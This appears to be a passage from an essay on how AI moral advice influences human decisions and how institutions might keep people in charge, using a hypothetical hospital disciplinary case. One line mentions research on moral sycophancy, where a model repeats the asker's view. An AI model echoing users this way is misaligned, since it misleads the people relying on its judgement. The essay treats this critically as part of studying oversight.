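*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of other people. The researchers, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong. They gave 165 participants 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. A second group joined a video call with six actors who gave the same scripted answers aloud. A third group heard answers from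 what they took to be an AI, and a fourth also heard the AI give a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against the norms the researchers expected participants to hold.

The "AI" was in fact a set of recordings in a robotic voice, triggered by an assistant. This let the researchers control exactly what each participant heard, though it means that they did not test any actual model. All participants spoke their answer and also wrote it on a form:

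| Source of the scripted answers | Distance from the reference answers (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56.2% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people significantly more than the one that didn't. The difference between it and the human group could be due to chance, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't establish that the two were equally influential. The paper also describes its measure confusingly. It says the reference answers came from the control group, but then staying close to them would indicate independence, not conformity. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

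As the last column shows, people facing the group often said one thing aloud and wrote another, so much of their agreement was for show. People who heard the AI almost always wrote what they had said. Venerina and her colleagues go too far in concluding that the AI that gave reasons had really changed minds, perhaps for good. They didn't question anyone again later, and people who feel no pressure from an audience have little reason to give two different answers. But an influence that people don't notice as pressure may be harder to resist. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted there was "something of a hint" in them but still felt the decision was entirely their own.

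### How people can object to a machine judge and still follow one

These results seem to conflict with a well-known finding that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred human deciders even when the machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce this aversion, although Bigman and Gray found the aversion difficult to remove completely.

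Later work suggests that people object to AI in some moral roles but not others. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deciding what is right from enforcing a rule already settled by someone else. Participants in its five studies rated AI above humans in the second role, apparently because they didn't suspect it of ulterior motives. In one example, a clothing company uses AI to check its suppliers for forced labour, and the AI doesn't have to decide whether forced labour is wrong. Staff at the hospital might similarly welcome a program that reports every breach of the visiting rule, whoever committed it. But deciding whether to pursue a particular breach is itself a moral judgement. If the program's reports also suggested sanctions, it would be taking on that judgement too, although staff had accepted it only to check compliance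 with the rule.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a researcher's account of two experiments, examines moral judgements where the norm is unclear. Participants read about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. Most people rate this as neither good nor bad, so they have no firm opinion to compare with the AI's. In one experiment, a manager then called the refusal good or bad, and people accepted the verdict about equally whether the manager was a human or an AI. In the other, a human and an AI evaluator disagreed, and people favoured the AI only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it.

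This may be because people hear a human manager's approval as an endorsement of revenge, and a machine's as the application of a rule. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the result needs repeating because it was the only positive one among several comparisons. Still, it suggests that people have no fixed liking or dislike for machine verdicts. If the ward manager wanted to warn the nurse and a model recommended leniency, her colleagues might prefer the model's recommendation.

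Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each use: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. People with more experience of AI were also more accepting, though this may be because people who approve of AI use it more.

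The two bodies of research are compatible because they measure different things. Surveys measure people's views about who should decide, whereas the experiments on advice measure what people do with an answer that is already in front of them. A panel member can sincerely oppose machine judges and sign a model's recommendation the same afternoon, because she regards herself as the judge and the model as her adviser. She objects to handing over the decision but does not feel that she is doing so. If people dislike AI decisions partly because they reduce accountability, her signature may also make the decision more acceptable to them, whether or not she has read the file.

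A vote on whether to have a machine judge is therefore a poor safeguard, since staff can vote no and still end up with one. If anything protects the nurse, it is how the hospital organises the work.

### A person who signs off

The most common arrangement is to have a person approve each of the machine's decisions. This is cheap, meets many legal demands for human involvement, and can work when reviewers have few cases and the mistakes are easy to see. But it is also the most vulnerable to the fourth step, because it requires people to do what Parasuraman and Manzey found they do badly.

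Rules against obvious errors help only a little. A bill in New York's senate would prohibit judges from relying on invented legal authority in their opinions, according to Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Such a ban wouldn't catch a judge who signs an AI-written opinion without reading it, if the citations are real.

Telling reviewers to overrule the machine more often isn't a solution either. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study in which only about 10 per cent of judges outperformed a program that predicts reoffending. In a hard decision like that one, most judges who trust themselves over the program will make more mistakes. In a soft decision, nobody can calculate how many reviewers outperform the model, so a low rate of disagreement could mean that the model is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention.

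A hospital could test whether reviewers check its recommendations by planting errors in some of them. Every month or so, it could include a recommendation that gives the wrong time for a visit or leaves out the nurse's statement, and count how many reviewers object. It would have to withdraw the planted letters before anyone received them. The test works only for factual errors, because there is no agreed example of a letter that gives mercy too little weight. But a reviewer who misses a wrong time they could have caught by checking the door log probably hasn't thought much about mercy either.

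### A person who decides first

Panel members can avoid anchoring by reaching their own view before they see the model's recommendation. For the nurse's hearing, each member would read the file, hear her out, and write down a provisional verdict with reasons. The chair would open the model's recommendation only after everyone had done this. The hospital's clerk would already have obtained it from the same file, leaving everyone's opinions out of the prompt, because the research on moral sycophancy suggests that the model might otherwise repeat the view of whoever was asking.

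Suppose the chair has written "quiet word, because she had minutes to decide and nobody to ask", and the model recommends a formal warning because a colleague turned another family away the week before. If the chair hadn't known about that family, she has learned something and may have good reason to change her mind. If she had already considered them, the model has added only a recommendation. Writing down whether she changed her verdict and why would give the nurse something to appeal against. A year of these notes would also show the hospital how often its panels move towards the model's recommendation without having learned anything new.

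This order has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestions for healthier meals, including one that had them decide first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and choosing ingredients is very different from judging a colleague.

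Deciding first also fails if the decider then asks the model to justify the decision. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided on an outcome and then had a language model write the justification. Judges who write their own opinions sometimes discover that the reasons don't support the result, and a model that can justify any result removes that check. According to the study, judges can easily overlook errors in an argument that supports what they have already decided. The panel should therefore write the final letter itself and ask the model to argue against the provisional verdict.

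If deciding first fails, the most likely reason is that it saves no time, since the panel does all its old work and then also reads the model's recommendation. A hospital that bought the model to clear a backlog will be tempted to drop the provisional verdicts, or panel members will start writing "warning?" in ten seconds so they can see the model's answer.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Another proposal is that the AI should never give a verdict. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two designs. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that works out what a user's own moral principles imply in each situation. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that this leaves the user to decide only whether to take the advice, which she can do without understanding how it follows from her principles. They preferred a Socratic assistant, which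 questions the user and helps her examine her reasons.

Liu and colleagues think the adviser is built on the mistaken assumption that a user has one stable set of values and that departures from it are errors, whereas people give the same values different weight in different situations, often for good reason. A panel member who told the program in January that equal treatment matters most may realize at the nurse's hearing in June that she would allow exceptions. A Socratic assistant suits her better because it could ask what is different about this case. Liu and colleagues add that the adviser's users needn't be as passive as Lara and Deckers feared, since they can reject the advice or look for a second opinion.

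Questions can also push someone towards a verdict. An assistant that asks "How would you explain this to the family who were turned away?" but never asks what it was like for a man to die without his daughter favours one side. The panel member may not notice, because she supplied all the answers herself. A hospital could check for this by counting the questions that favour each side in a sample of cases. It would also have to stop tired users from opening an ordinary chatbot in another window and asking it for the answer.

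### Rivelli's division between finding and justifying

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, allows the AI to do more. He borrows Hans Reichenbach's distinction, from the philosophy of science, between how somebody arrives at an idea and what justifies it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but only the evidence can support it. Similarly, an AI may suggest considerations and options, but the fact that it suggested them must not count in their favour.

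Rivelli argues that training data can't determine which moral outlook a machine should adopt, so people have to supply the values and remain responsible for them. In his terms, a language model can display an argument, but only a person can assert one. An argument can be good no matter who produced it, so his rule is most convincing as a rule about who must answer for the decision.

He turns it into a procedure. People choose the guiding principle, work with a model to draft several competing proposals, and pass these to a committee of other people, who debate them without the model. The committee may reject them all. If it accepts one, it must record its own reasons, track the results, and revise the decision if they are disappointing.

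Rivelli takes seriously the objection that the committee will just approve whatever it receives. He replies that several competing proposals force people to compare, that a clear step-by-step procedure is easier to criticise than an eloquent recommendation, and that nobody can give "the model suggested it" as a reason. These are sensible precautions, but he offers no experiment showing that they work. Competing proposals can also narrow the debate, because a committee that picks the best of three drafts may feel thorough and never think of a fourth.

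Under this rule, the clerk at the nurse's hearing would ask the model for considerations on every side and forbid it to recommend anything. Its list might include one the panel had missed, that the rota left a junior nurse alone with a dying patient and nobody senior to call. The panel would check the rota and confirm this, then put the list away, argue the case and write in the letter that the hospital shares the blame. Although the model found the consideration, the panel would have decided how much it mattered and could defend it if anyone objected.

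The list could sway the panel through what it leaves out or puts first. Nine points about equal treatment and one about the dying man would favour a warning without recommending it. Venerina and colleagues' experiment adds to the worry, because the AI's answers had little influence on their own and much more when it gave reasons. Rivelli's rule excludes bare answers but allows reasons. The reasons in the experiment always came with an answer, so nobody knows whether they would be as influential alone. Until somebody finds out, panel members should write their own lists before they read the model's, which combines this arrangement with deciding first.

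His procedure also suits rules better than verdicts. He has in mind explicit instructions, such as "if a doctor expects the patient to die within a day, the nurse in charge may admit two relatives at any hour and must record it". A hospital could draft, debate and revise a visiting rule this way, which would help the next nurse who faces the same choice, but no set of instructions would determine how much blame this nurse deserves.

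### Showing how much the answers vary

Nielsen and colleagues blame part of the problem on the chat window, which shows one confident answer and hides the others the model might have given. Their example is Judge Newsom's trampoline case. Google had replaced Bard, one of the chatbots he consulted, with Gemini three months before the court issued its decision. When Nielsen and colleagues put his questions to the newer model, the answers differed in overall direction as well as wording. Newsom had printed his exchanges in an appendix, but readers couldn't tell from it how easily the answers could change.

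They recommend tools such as ChainForge, a free program that sends several wordings of a question to several models many times and saves all the answers. With it, Krügel's participants would have seen ChatGPT argue both sides, and a panel could see whether a verdict on the nurse depends on how the manager phrased the question.

The interface is less useful when the answers agree. If 48 of 50 runs recommend a warning, the panel may treat them as 48 independent opinions. A display designed to encourage doubt would then make the panel more confident than a single answer would have. Companies also have little reason to build such displays into their products, since few want to show users that their model gives conflicting answers.

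### Only the mechanical cases

Posner and Saran suggest automating only mechanical, low-stakes cases and having people review the results. This fits their car-crash experiment, in which GPT-5 applied a clear rule without error. At the hospital, a program could decide whether a timesheet was late or a training certificate had expired, while the nurse's case would go to the panel.

The two conditions don't always go together. The car-crash question was largely mechanical under Wyoming's rule, but half a million dollars depended on it. Small decisions can also add up to large ones. If three late timesheets lead to a disciplinary hearing, the nurse will arrive with a machine-compiled record, which the panel may treat as neutral background. Somebody also has to sort the cases, and a program that classified the nurse's case as "visiting after hours, rule clear, no exception applies" would have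 settled every soft question in it before any person saw the file.

Human review is also weakest here, because someone who has to review a thousand timesheets won't read them all carefully. The hospital would do better to check a random sample thoroughly and let anyone who objects have a person review the case from the beginning.

The rule also conflicts with what people want help with. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in difficult cases, because they can manage the easy ones alone. Newsom's case fits this hypothesis, since he opened a chatbot only after puzzling over the trampoline for what he described as "hours and hours (and hours)". A panel chair who has spent two evenings on the nurse's file and still can't decide will be tempted to do the same, and she will be poorly placed to tell whether the answer is any good.
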